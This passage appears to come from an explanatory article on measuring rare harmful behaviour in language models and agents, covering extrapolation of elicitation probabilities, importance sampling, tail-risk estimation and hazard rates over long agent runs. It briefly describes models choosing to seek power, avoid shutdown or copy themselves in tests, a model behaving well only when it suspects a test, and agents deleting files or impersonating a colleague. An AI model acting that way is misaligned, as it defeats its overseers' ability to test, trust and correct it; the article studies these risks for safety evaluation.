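Sampling on this scale requires a very accurate judge. A judge that wrongly flagged 1 safe answer in 10,000 would have a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one answer in a set of 10,000 safe ones. Errors alone could then produce a figure not far below Llama's 74 percent. The result for Olmo-3-7B makes this explanation less likely. The same error rate would have put at least 63 percent of requests in its last column, but only 17.9 percent were there. If errors were equally likely on every request, the judge wrongly flagged at most about 1 in 50,000 of Olmo's answers. The judge could still have made more errors on another model's style of refusal, and Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

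The experiment used more than 3 million answers per model, but even that many can't measure very small probabilities. By the rule of three, a request with no harmful answers in 10,000 tries could still have an elicitation probability of 3 in 10,000.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

In most of its experiments, Anthropic chose one specific harmful sentence for each topic and calculated its probability instead of sampling repeatedly. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so multiplying the probabilities of the sentence's tokens gives the probability that the model will write that sentence in response to a given query. This takes a single pass through the model, even if the probability is one in a billion.

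The researchers then had to forecast the highest elicitation probabilities in a much larger set of queries. The riskiest of 1,000 queries is typically around the top 0.1 percent of all queries by risk, and the riskiest of 100,000 is around the top 0.001 percent. A test of 1,000 queries will probably include none from the top 0.001 percent, so researchers must extrapolate those queries' risk from the ones they tested.

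The researchers first give each query a score, −log(−log p), where p is its elicitation probability and the logarithms are natural. The score rises with p, and any score converts back to a probability below 1. They take the ten highest scores in the test and pair each with the share of queries that scored at least as high. In a test of 1,000 queries, these shares run from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. They then fit a straight line relating the scores to the logarithms of the shares. For a deployment of n queries, they extend the line to a share of 1/n, read off the score and convert it back to a probability.

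The straight-line fit is based on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many independent draws approximately follows one of three families of distributions. In the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share of draws above a given level falls in a straight line once the level is high enough. Anthropic's argument that elicitation scores belong to this family is partly an analogy with how language models' errors shrink during training, so the case for it depends mostly on how well the forecasts work.

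Suppose the top 1 percent of queries in a test have elicitation probabilities of at least 10^-6, and the top 0.1 percent have at least 10^-4. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the line passes through both points.

| Share of queries | −log p | Score | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 13.8 | −2.63 | 0.000001 (measured) |
| Top 0.1% | 9.2 | −2.22 | 0.0001 (measured) |
| Top 0.01% | 6.1 | −1.81 | 0.002 (forecast) |
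| Top 0.001% | 4.1 | −1.41 | 0.017 (forecast) |

Each tenfold reduction in the share adds 0.41 to the score, which divides −log p by 1.5. The probability rises by a factor of 100 from the first row to the second, about 22 from the second to the third and about 8 from the third to the fourth. Extending a straight line through the plain logarithms of the probabilities would have repeated the factor of 100 at each step and given a probability of 1 at the top 0.001 percent.

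If this curve described every query, the average elicitation probability would be about 1.3 in a million. A model that answered 100,000 queries once each would then have about a 12 percent chance of giving at least one harmful answer. More than 90 percent of that risk would come from the riskiest 0.1 percent of queries, and a test of 1,000 queries contains only one of those on average.

Finding no harmful answers in a sample of 1,000 gives a much weaker result, since there could still be up to 300 in the next 100,000. The forecast is about 0.13, but it is right only if the line continues beyond the data, while the upper bound holds for any pattern of risk across queries.

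### How accurate the forecasts were

Anthropic tested the method on 19 topics involving dangerous chemicals and biological agents. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 queries meant to elicit instructions, and the researchers filtered out queries that already contained the key term in the answer. They used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries as tests and separate sets of 10,000 to 90,000 as simulated deployments. They evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each.

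The forecast of the highest elicitation probability in the deployment was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, but its average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. Even if every forecast in the 72 percent had been wrong by a full factor of ten, the other 28 percent would have to be wrong by more than a factor of 1,000 on average. The average error fell from 2.0 orders of magnitude in tests with 100 queries to 1.3 in tests with 1,000.

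The forecast was too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for Anthropic's simpler baseline. Underestimates matter more than overestimates when a developer is deciding whether to release a model. The baseline fits a normal distribution to all the scores, so the shape of its tail depends mainly on ordinary queries.

The researchers also use the same line to forecast the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 50 percent, and the probability of at least one harmful output when every query in the deployment receives one answer. The table converts the average errors into factors.

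| Forecast | Typical error, line through the ten highest scores | Typical error, normal distribution |
|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability | factor of 50 | factor of 240 |
| Share of queries above a threshold | factor of 6 | factor of 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one harmful output | factor of 20 | factor of 330 |

A fixed sentence is an imperfect measure of harm because a model can give the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller check, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers to each of 10,000 queries from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key term, such as a necessary ingredient. Forecasts of the highest elicitation probability were off by a factor of only about 1.5. This task was easier, though, because deployments contained at most 10,000 queries and a few hundred samples can't measure very small probabilities.

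In another experiment, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet generate 100,000 system prompts, a developer's standing instructions to a model. They then used multiple-choice questions to measure how often the same model, given these prompts, chose to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The forecasts were wrong by about 15 percent on average, but the researchers caution that a model may behave differently when it isn't choosing between two written options.

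They also describe weaknesses in the method. The forecast uses only ten points, so it depends heavily on which queries happen to be in the test. In the worked example, if the top 0.1 percent had reached 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the top 0.001 percent would have dropped from 0.017 to 0.003. The test may also be too small to reach the part of the distribution where the line is straight.

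A distribution can also change shape beyond the range the test sampled. Suppose that 1 query in 50,000 is an unusual kind that elicits the behaviour 90 percent of the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing none of these, and the forecast would then still be 0.017, but a deployment of 100,000 queries has an 86 percent chance of containing at least one.

Anthropic's simulated deployments were at most three orders of magnitude larger than the tests, because checking the estimates against millions or billions of queries would have cost too much. The researchers expect the method to work at larger scales and say it would need only slightly more extrapolation. But going from 1,000 queries to ChatGPT's daily traffic would extend the line across more than six orders of magnitude, based on data that cover one order of magnitude.

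### Importance sampling

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, gave an earlier general statement of the problem. They wanted to estimate how likely a model's output is to meet a given condition, over a distribution of inputs, when that probability is too small to measure by ordinary sampling. Nearly every sample fails to meet the condition, so the estimate is zero whether the true probability is 10^-10 or 10^-20. Their models always chose the most probable token, so the randomness came entirely from the inputs. Angell and colleagues hold the input fixed and study the randomness in the model's output.

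Both studies use importance sampling, a standard technique for measuring rare events. The tester samples from a different distribution, called the proposal, in which the failure is more common, and then corrects for the difference. Each failure counts in proportion to its likelihood ratio, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the proposal. With k samples, the estimate is

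(1/k) × the sum of h(x) × p(x)/q(x),

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of output x under the original model and the proposal, and h(x) is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 otherwise.

For example, suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, and a proposal gives it with probability 1 in 5. The likelihood ratio is 0.0005. A thousand samples from the proposal contain about 200 harmful answers. Weighting each by 0.0005 gives a total of about 0.1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct probability of 0.0001. A thousand samples from the original model would contain no harmful answers 90 percent of the time.

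Angell and colleagues used versions of each model altered to give harmful answers more often. They compared candidate versions on a tenth of the requests, then used the one with the steadiest estimates for all the requests. Its estimates generally matched those from 10,000 ordinary samples but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of 1 in 10,000. The method also worked for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and made-up facts, and it saved the most samples when the behaviour was rarest.

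The comparison with ordinary sampling can confirm only the higher estimates. Ten thousand samples can't verify an estimate far below 1 in 10,000, and the researchers excluded requests from the comparison when those samples contained no harmful answer. Some of their estimates are far below 1 in 10,000, including one of 5 in a trillion for a request to Phi-4.

### When the proposal misses a kind of failure

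An importance-sampling estimate is correct on average as long as the proposal can produce every failure that the original model can, but a single estimate can still be badly wrong. Suppose the model in the example also gives a second harmful answer with probability 1 in 10,000, but the proposal gives that answer only once in a million samples. The true probability of harm is then 0.0002. In 999 out of 1,000 experiments, the tester never sees the second answer and estimates about 0.0001, which is half the true value, and the tester can't detect the error from the samples. In the remaining experiment, the second answer appears once with a likelihood ratio of 100, and the estimate jumps to about 0.1. This rare overestimate brings the average over many experiments up to the true value.

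Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, call this under-coverage. They also point out that some methods need examples of the failure to construct the proposal, and collecting those examples can take a great many samples. Their method instead trains the proposal with a signal of progress towards the failure and monitors how uneven the likelihood ratios become. They tested it against independently obtained reference probabilities for more than 300 unusual events that were harmless enough to verify, such as the appearance of particular tokens. For token events with probabilities between 10^-7 and 10^-9, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, with training included. The models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters, because checking so many estimates takes a lot of sampling.

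A more recent method needs no proposal. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) generate all text with the original model but pause at intervals to choose which partial answers to continue. They use the model's internal values to estimate how likely each partial answer is to end in the rare event, and group the answers by that estimate. They then copy answers in small, promising groups and drop some from large, ordinary ones, adjusting the answers' weights to keep each group's total the same.

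Suppose 100 partial answers start with equal weights of 0.01 and two of them look promising. The method might continue 50 copies from those two, each with a weight of 0.0004, and 50 from the other 98. If three of the promising copies end in a harmful answer and none of the others do, the estimate is 0.0012. The estimate is correct on average however the tester groups the answers, but poor grouping makes it less precise. The samples remain usable if the tester later changes the definition of harm, whereas a proposal built for the old definition may rarely produce what the new one covers.

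Dorman and colleagues take another approach in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026). They repeatedly change generated texts, guided by a score. They studied extremes of readability in a small model trained on children's stories and found highly repetitive text that no human would write. Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events and found no instances of those with probabilities below about 1 in 100,000.

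### Estimating without finding a failure

A failure might be too hard to find even by searching for it directly. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code calculated from its input. Finding an input that produces one particular code is practically impossible, but estimating that code's probability is easy because the codes behave like random numbers.

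They therefore also tried to estimate probabilities from the model's activations, the values it computes internally. Their main method of this kind splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts and treats them as independent. Pairing every first part with every second part turns 65,536 samples into about 4.3 billion artificial combinations, some of which may produce the rare output even if no real sample did.

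The experiment used very small models with one to four layers and target tokens with true probabilities between 10^-9 and 10^-5. Wu and Hilton established those probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs through each model, while each estimation method could use only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling gave the best estimates, followed by the method that recombines activations, and both did better than ordinary sampling.

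*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did this work, explains why the organisation wants such methods despite these results. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if 20 internal features are active at once, and each is active 1 percent of the time. If the features are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^-40, which can be calculated without finding an example. Such a calculation might also expose a model that behaves well only when it suspects a test. Even a model that is very good at recognising tests should have some small chance of failing to recognise one, which would raise its estimated probability of catastrophe above that of a harmless model.

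This calculation assumes that the features are independent. If the 20 features tended to be active together, the probability could be as high as 1 percent. The organisation also says it doesn't know how to build the detector these calculations need, which would have to recognise catastrophic actions reliably without flagging useful ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) continues the work on activations with trained language models, and adaptively concentrates samples in the regions where the rare event occurs.

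### Changes in the queries

All these estimates apply to particular queries or a particular distribution of queries. To test their sensitivity to wording, Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite each of 309 StrongREJECT requests 25 times. The rewrites generally kept the meaning and weren't designed to defeat safeguards, yet some changed the estimated probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimate for Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28 percent.

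Ordinary sampling confirmed the effect. With 100 answers per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11 percent of a set of original requests, and to 61 percent when each was replaced by its rewrite with the highest estimated risk. A low probability of a harmful answer to one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will answer safely when another user words the same request differently.

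Measuring many wordings works better. The researchers put 30 percent of the rewrites in a test set and used the estimates from it to forecast the highest risk among the other 70 percent. If F is the share of test queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, the chance that n new queries include at least one above τ is 1 − F^n. The forecasts were reliable, but the conditions were favourable. Because the split was random, nearly every request in the 70 percent also had rewrites in the test set. The simulated deployment was also only slightly more than twice the size of the test.

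Anthropic's researchers randomly split one pool of queries into test and deployment sets, so their experiments didn't capture changes in user behaviour. In real use, attackers adapt to a new model's defences, and ordinary users try tasks that earlier models couldn't do. The researchers suggest building tests from past use or a small beta release, and repeating the forecast during deployment, when developers can calculate elicitation probabilities for real queries.

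### Longer outputs and agents

These methods also require access that many testers lack. Calculating a sentence's probability requires the model's token probabilities, and Angell and colleagues needed the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Developers have both for their own models, but an outside tester who can only send messages and read replies has to rely on repeated sampling.

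Forecasts that use a fixed sentence are also harder to make for models that write out their reasoning before answering. The sentence's probability depends on the reasoning before it, so the tester would have to average over many samples of reasoning rather than compute the overall probability in a single pass. Importance sampling can treat the reasoning as part of the output, but that makes the output much longer.

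Long answers are a serious problem for importance sampling because the likelihood ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If the probabilities under the original model and the proposal differ by about 10 percent at each token, randomly up or down, then 1,000 answers of 100 tokens sampled from the proposal have an effective sample size of roughly 370. At 1,000 tokens per answer, a few enormous ratios dominate the estimate and the effective sample size falls below one. Angell and colleagues reduce the mismatch by using the proposal to generate only the beginning of each answer. The original model generates the rest, so the ratio for each of those tokens is exactly 1.

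Their experiments covered only single answers from models without separate reasoning. They describe how to extend the method to conversations by having a simulated user respond to each answer, but they didn't test this. Testing an agent would also require a simulated environment. Yang and colleagues have agents in mind, such as one that deletes a production database, but their experiments also used text from small language models.

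The developer with 1,000 clean half-hour episodes could in principle measure an elicitation probability for each task. If the episodes covered 1,000 different tasks, running each task 10,000 times would take 10 million episodes, or about seven months with 1,000 copies in parallel. If importance sampling cut this twentyfold for agents, as it does for short answers, the runs would take about ten days. They would give a far better estimate of harm in the first half-hour of a run, but would not measure harm in the hours after that.

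## From risk per step to risk per week

An agent that runs for a week takes thousands of actions, and any one of them could cause harm. Suppose that each action causes harm with probability p, regardless of what happened earlier. As with test episodes, N actions are all harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, so the cumulative risk is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

As long as the risk is small, it grows almost in proportion to N. If p is 1 in 100,000, an agent that takes 100 actions an hour has a 0.1 percent risk of causing harm in an hour and a 2.4 percent risk in a day. The growth then slows, because a probability can't exceed 1. The risk is about 15 percent after a week and over 99.9 percent after a year.

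This formula gives every action the same risk. To let the risk change during a run, divide the run into short intervals of length Δt. If h(t) is the hazard at time t, the agent gets through one interval without harm with probability of about 1 − h(t)Δt, given no harm so far. Multiplying these probabilities together and letting the intervals shrink gives e^(−H(t)), where H(t) is the cumulative hazard, the integral of h from the start of the run to time t. The cumulative risk is then

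1 − e^(−H(t)).

If the hazard is a constant λ, H(t) is simply λt.

### A week of running after a clean test

The developer's 1,000 half-hour episodes contained 50,000 actions and no harm, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 6 harmful events per 100,000 actions. The agent takes 16,800 actions in a week. At the upper bound, it would cause an average of about one harmful event a week, which matches the result of the 3X/T rule. Its cumulative risk for the week would be 63 percent, so the test doesn't rule out that the agent is more likely than not to cause harm in its first week.

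If the rate is at its upper bound, the chance of a clean exposure of length T is exactly 0.05, so the chance of a clean exposure of any length X is 0.05^(X/T). The upper bound on the cumulative risk over X is therefore 1 − 0.05^(X/T). The table applies this formula to the developer's 500 hours of testing.

| Length of the run | Upper bound on the chance of harm |
|---|---|
| Half an hour | 0.3% |
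| 8 hours | 4.7% |
| 1 day | 13% |
| 1 week | 63% |
| 4 weeks | 98% |

To lower the bound for a week to 1 percent, the developer needs 298 agent-weeks of clean exposure. That is about 100,000 half-hour episodes, which 1,000 copies could complete in about 50 hours. To bound the chance of any harm from a fleet of 1,000 agents in one week at 1 percent, the developer needs 1,000 times as much exposure, even if the agents fail independently. The same 1,000 copies would take almost six years to complete it.

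### A hazard that changes during the run

These results assume a constant hazard, which the developer's test can't confirm. Its half-hour episodes bound H only at half an hour, and running more of them would tighten that bound but not extend it to longer times.

To see how much this matters, suppose H(t) is proportional to t^k. The time to the first event then follows a Weibull distribution, which statisticians use to model how long things last. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls during the run if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. A week contains 336 half-hours, so the cumulative hazard for the week is 336^k times that for the first half-hour. The table assumes that the risk in the first half-hour is 1 in 10,000.

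| k | Cumulative hazard, week against first half-hour | Risk over the week | Hazard at the end of the week, against the average in the first half-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 59 times | 0.6% | about one-eighth |
| 1 | 336 times | 3.3% | the same |
| 1.5 | 6,159 times | 46% | 27 times |

Half-hour tests could not distinguish these three agents, no matter how many were run. Replacing the 1 in 10,000 with the developer's upper bound of 0.3 percent gives an upper bound for the week of 16 percent when k is 0.7, 63 percent when k is 1, and almost 100 percent when k is 1.5.

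A real hazard does not have to follow such a smooth curve. An agent's log, like the counter that returns to zero after 65,535 runs, might cause no trouble until the third day, when it fills the disk and the agent starts losing customer records.

Testing for whole weeks avoids the assumption about the hazard. The developer could have spent almost the same 500 hours on three week-long runs. Three clean weeks also give an upper bound of about 63 percent on the risk for a week, and the calculation requires only that the test weeks are independent and resemble later ones. With 299 clean week-long runs, the bound would fall to 1 percent. The computing time is about the same as for short episodes, though the test can't take less than a week. The harder part is giving each agent a realistic week of files, messages and outside events, and then checking a week of its actions for harm.

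### Time horizons and half-lives

Researchers know little about how the hazard of harm changes during a run. They have much more data on how often agents fail to complete tasks, largely from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. But task failure and harm are different events. An agent that gives up may have done no damage, and an agent that completes its task may have deleted someone's files along the way. Some harms also require many successful steps.

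METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and measures how often AI agents succeed at the same tasks. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Kwa and colleagues at METR introduced the 50 percent time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that an AI model completes half the time. METR finds it by fitting an S-shaped curve to the model's success rates against the logarithm of human time. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of about 110 minutes.

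The horizon measures a task's difficulty, not how long an agent can run. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR also doesn't count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems.

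Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a person would need to do the task. The 50 percent horizon is then a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a half-life of one hour succeeds at half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord suggested this happens because a long task is a chain of subtasks, and failing any one of them fails the whole task.

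This model also predicts how much shorter a task must be for an agent to do it more reliably. The 80 percent horizon should be ln 0.8/ln 0.5 times the 50 percent horizon, or about a third of it. METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 15 and 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The 99 percent horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50 percent horizon, or less than a minute for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

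The constant-hazard model fit people less well. They succeeded on about 50 percent of tasks that took an hour and a half, so the model predicts a success rate of about 6 percent at 12 hours. The observed rate was above 20 percent. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, or that the graph combined people of different abilities.

Hamilton (2026) then fitted Weibull curves to METR's data and found that k was below 1 for every model. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the most capable models, and about 0.37 for people. More capable models had lower hazards overall, but k didn't fall consistently as models improved. Hamilton concluded that agents become more reliable as they work, rather than accumulating errors.

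These results persuaded Ord to give up the constant half-life in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026. The change makes long tasks look easier and very high reliability look harder to reach. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of one hour, lowering k from 1 to 0.6 raises the predicted success rate on eight-hour tasks from 0.4 percent to 9 percent, but shortens the 99 percent horizon from 52 seconds to 3 seconds.

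The data don't clearly favour the Weibull curve over METR's own. Hamilton found that each curve fitted better for seven of the models. The curves nearly match at success rates between 20 and 80 percent, but Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99 percent horizon one-twentieth as long as METR's. Hamilton estimates that distinguishing the curves at failure rates of around 1 in 10,000 would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks. The harm rates that worry developers are often even lower, so neither curve would be reliable for estimating them even if harm behaved like task failure.

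### How mixed tasks imitate a falling hazard

A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks can show a falling hazard even if each task's hazard is constant. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance of failing in each hour of an easy task and a 50 percent chance in each hour of a hard one, and a tester starts 1,000 runs of each.

| Hour | Easy runs still going at the start | Hard runs still going at the start | Failures in the hour | Failure rate among all runs still going |
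|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 510 | 25.5% |
| 2 | 990 | 500 | 260 | 17.4% |
| 3 | 980 | 250 | 135 | 11.0% |
| 4 | 970 | 125 | 72 | 6.6% |
| 10 | 914 | 2 | 10 | 1.1% |

The failure rate drops from 25.5 to 1.1 percent even though no run has become safer. Most of the hard runs failed in the first few hours, so almost all of the remaining runs are easy.

METR doesn't follow runs hour by hour, but comparing tasks of different lengths has the same effect. With an equal mix of easy and hard tasks at each length, the agent succeeds at 74.5 percent of one-hour tasks and 61.5 percent of two-hour tasks. Treating the difference as failures during the second hour gives a failure rate of 17.4 percent for that hour, as in the table. A developer could make the same mistake with records from a fleet of agents. Harm per agent-hour might fall during the week because operators have already stopped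 the agents with the riskiest jobs, even though each remaining agent is as dangerous as it was on Monday.

Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that the horizon curve can reveal little about it. The proof assumes that tasks differ in difficulty and that the hazard within each task follows a Weibull curve with the same k. If a Weibull curve fitted to the whole benchmark has a k of 0.6, the k within tasks could be 0.6 or anything higher, so the hazard within tasks could be constant or even rising. In one simulation, Zhao mixed tasks of different difficulty, each with a constant hazard. The fitted curve had a k of 0.53, which would have looked like a steeply falling hazard.

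Testing more tasks wouldn't solve this problem, because even a perfectly measured curve of this shape could come from tasks whose hazards rise over time. Hamilton's fits are therefore not evidence that an agent becomes more reliable as it works.

### What repeated runs add

Running the same task more than once provides the missing information by showing how much tasks differ. METR runs each task six times independently. It reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third and has mixed results on the rest. Differences that large between tasks could produce much of the apparent fall in the hazard.

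Zhao's test of this idea compares two runs of a task with one run of a task twice as long. For a task with difficulty Z, one run succeeds with probability e^(−Z × H(t)), where t is the time a person would need. Two independent runs both succeed with probability e^(−2Z × H(t)), the same as one run with twice the cumulative hazard. If the hazard is constant, doubling a task's length also doubles its cumulative hazard, so two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as one run of a two-hour task succeeds.

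The mixed benchmark above passes this test. Two runs of a one-hour task both succeed 98 percent of the time if the task is easy and 25 percent if it is hard. The average is 61.5 percent, the same as the success rate for one run of a two-hour task. If the hazard rises during a task, the task doesn't need to be twice as long for one run to have the same success rate as two runs of the original. In general, its length must increase by a factor of 2^(1/k), which is 1.4 if k is 2 and 2.7 if k is 0.7.

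Zhao applied the test to METR's public data, estimating 1/k for each model. A value above 1 would mean a falling hazard. No model's 95 percent interval lay entirely above 1 in any of the main analyses, so the data provide no good evidence that hazards fall within tasks.

Some evidence suggests that they rise. In METR's older dataset, the intervals for all five of the most capable models lay below 1, even when Zhao compared only runs launched in different batches. The estimate for GPT-5 was 0.30 (interval 0.12 to 0.54), which means that lengthening a task by about a quarter had the same effect as requiring a second success. In the newer dataset, three of the five models Zhao could test this way had intervals below 1. When Zhao compared all runs but kept only tasks with human times measured by METR, none of ten models had an interval below 1.

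Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of the same data, which also suggests a rising hazard. On average across models, the 50 percent horizon was about 2.3 or 2.4 times shorter when an agent had to succeed in four runs out of four. A constant hazard would have made it four times shorter.

These results depend on three assumptions that METR's data can't confirm. First, runs of the same task must be independent once the task's difficulty is accounted for. A server problem that affects several runs at once would make their outcomes agree, which would make the hazard appear to rise. Comparing runs from different batches avoids this unless the problem lasts across batches. Second, the mix of easy and hard tasks must be the same at every length. Third, the horizon curve must have the shape that METR fits.

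The most important assumption is that a long task is like a shorter one that lasts longer. METR never tests the same task at two lengths. If tasks that take people longer also tend to be harder per minute for agents, Zhao's test would give the same result even if no agent became less reliable as it worked. Zhao suggests cutting the same task at several points and running each version repeatedly.

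So the developer can't use METR's data to justify either k = 0.7 or k = 1.5. The data concern task failure, which is a different kind of failure, and even for that they don't show whether the hazard rises or falls.

### Errors that carry over, and recovery

In controlled experiments, researchers can lengthen a task without making its steps harder. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave language models a dictionary that matched short words to whole numbers. In each turn, the researchers named a word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Nearly all the models were almost always right on the first turn. Yet even the best model in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake.

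A model that was right 99 percent of the time on every step would have less than an even chance of completing a task of 69 or more steps without a mistake. The models in the experiment did much worse because their accuracy fell as they went on. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the record of earlier turns to contain a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with a fully correct record, accuracy was lower on turn 100 than on turn 1, and each increase in the share of wrong answers lowered accuracy on turn 100 further. Some models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect on turn 100 with a correct record, but they also did worse when the record contained errors.

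One mistake can therefore raise the risk at each step for the rest of a run. The effect disappeared in versions of Qwen3 that reason at length before answering. They were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Many current agents reason this way, so the effect may be weaker in them. Real agent work is also far messier than adding numbers, though the researchers report the same kind of failure in more realistic tests, such as online shopping.

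The figure of 69 steps also assumes that a mistake is final. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model with made-up numbers to show how much recovery matters. In each step, an agent with no uncorrected error has a 3 percent chance of making one. An agent with an uncorrected error has a 5 percent chance of failing irreversibly in each step, unless it recovers first. Without recovery, the agent has about an 11 percent chance of lasting 100 steps. A 25 percent chance of recovering in each step raises this to 64 percent.

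In the same model, a short test can underestimate long-run risk. A fresh agent starts without errors, so it can't fail irreversibly in the first step. The hazard then rises as more agents carry uncorrected errors. Without recovery, 94.5 percent of agents last 10 steps. A tester who assumed a constant hazard would predict that 57 percent last 100 steps, about five times the true figure. With recovery, the hazard soon levels off, and the tester would predict 72 percent, much closer to the true 64 percent.

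Measured recovery rates can be low. *ReflectPO* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B, a small model, on two benchmarks that required many steps and tool calls. The model made at least one error in 79 percent of runs on one benchmark and 96 percent on the other. It later corrected about 19 percent of its wrong steps, and it corrected every error in only 14 percent of the runs that had any. Another model judged these errors and corrections, so some counts may be wrong. A larger model than Qwen3-8B may do much better.

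Wang and colleagues also studied 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems. The original error typically appeared 18 percent of the way into the run, and the visible failure followed after a median gap of 67 percent of the run. In 72 percent of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it. Because the researchers chose only failed runs, these figures don't show how often agents recover from errors. Claude annotated the runs, which adds some uncertainty.

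In one reported case, an agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where some code was. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent its remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. A test that ended just after the message would not have shown the wait.

A half-hour episode may likewise end after an agent has made a serious mistake but before the consequences appear. If graders look only for visible damage, they will record a pass. The developer could learn more from existing episodes by having graders also count uncorrected errors. If a thousand episodes showed no harm but 300 uncorrected errors, the developer would have poor grounds for assuming a constant hazard over the rest of the week.

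### The longest tests

Researchers can estimate a hazard without assuming how it changes from step to step by recording when each run ends. For each step, they calculate the share of runs reaching it that ended there. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) uses this approach, with a separate baseline for every step, to study when agents first make a claim that ends the episode. The episodes stop at step 20, which the developer's agent reaches after 12 minutes. If an agent in the study hasn't made a claim by that step, the researchers know only that it would have taken longer.

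METR's tasks are far longer, but few are long enough to measure the best current models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the test suite from 170 to 228 tasks and increased the number that take 8 hours or more from 14 to 31. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. At most those 31 tasks, or 14 percent of the suite, can take 16 hours or more. METR had to build much longer tasks, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026).

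METR's task suite can reveal little at this length. In March 2026, METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and estimated a 50 percent horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95 percent interval of 8.5 to 55 hours, according to The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*. A forum post, *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, notes that 82 of METR's tasks take people four minutes or less. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded on 98 percent of these, so they add almost no information about its horizon. The post calls for tasks that take between 16 hours and 5 days.

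The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting errors in these times might reduce the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. Horizons also vary between kinds of work. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to operate a computer by sight than for software tasks. A long horizon in programming is therefore weak evidence that the same model is reliable in other jobs.

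Agents usually work several times faster than people, so an agent might need only a few hours for a task that takes a person 16. Even METR's longest tasks therefore probably provide little evidence about how an agent behaves on its sixth day of running continuously.

A developer who can't test for a week could instead change how the agent runs. If the agent restarts every half hour with an empty memory and clean files, its week consists of 336 fresh episodes, and the upper bound of 63 percent no longer depends on the hazard after the first half-hour. Sinha and colleagues found that removing earlier turns from a model's input reduced the effect of past mistakes, so restarts might also lower the risk. But the bound would still apply only to harms that can't build up outside the agent, since a restart doesn't retract a sent message or restore a deleted database. The agent would also lose the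 continuity that makes a week-long run useful for work such as debugging a complex system.

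## Harms that build up over many steps

The calculations so far cover harms that a single action can cause, but other harms take many actions. *AgentHazard* (2026), a benchmark for agents that operate computers, tests for cases where each step looks reasonable on its own but the steps together lead to unauthorized access or destructive changes. Sometimes an agent has to complete several stages before it can do any damage. In other cases, thousands of small errors add up to harm even though each one is within tolerance. A grader who looks for a harmful event in each half-hour episode can miss both kinds of harm.

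### The milestone method

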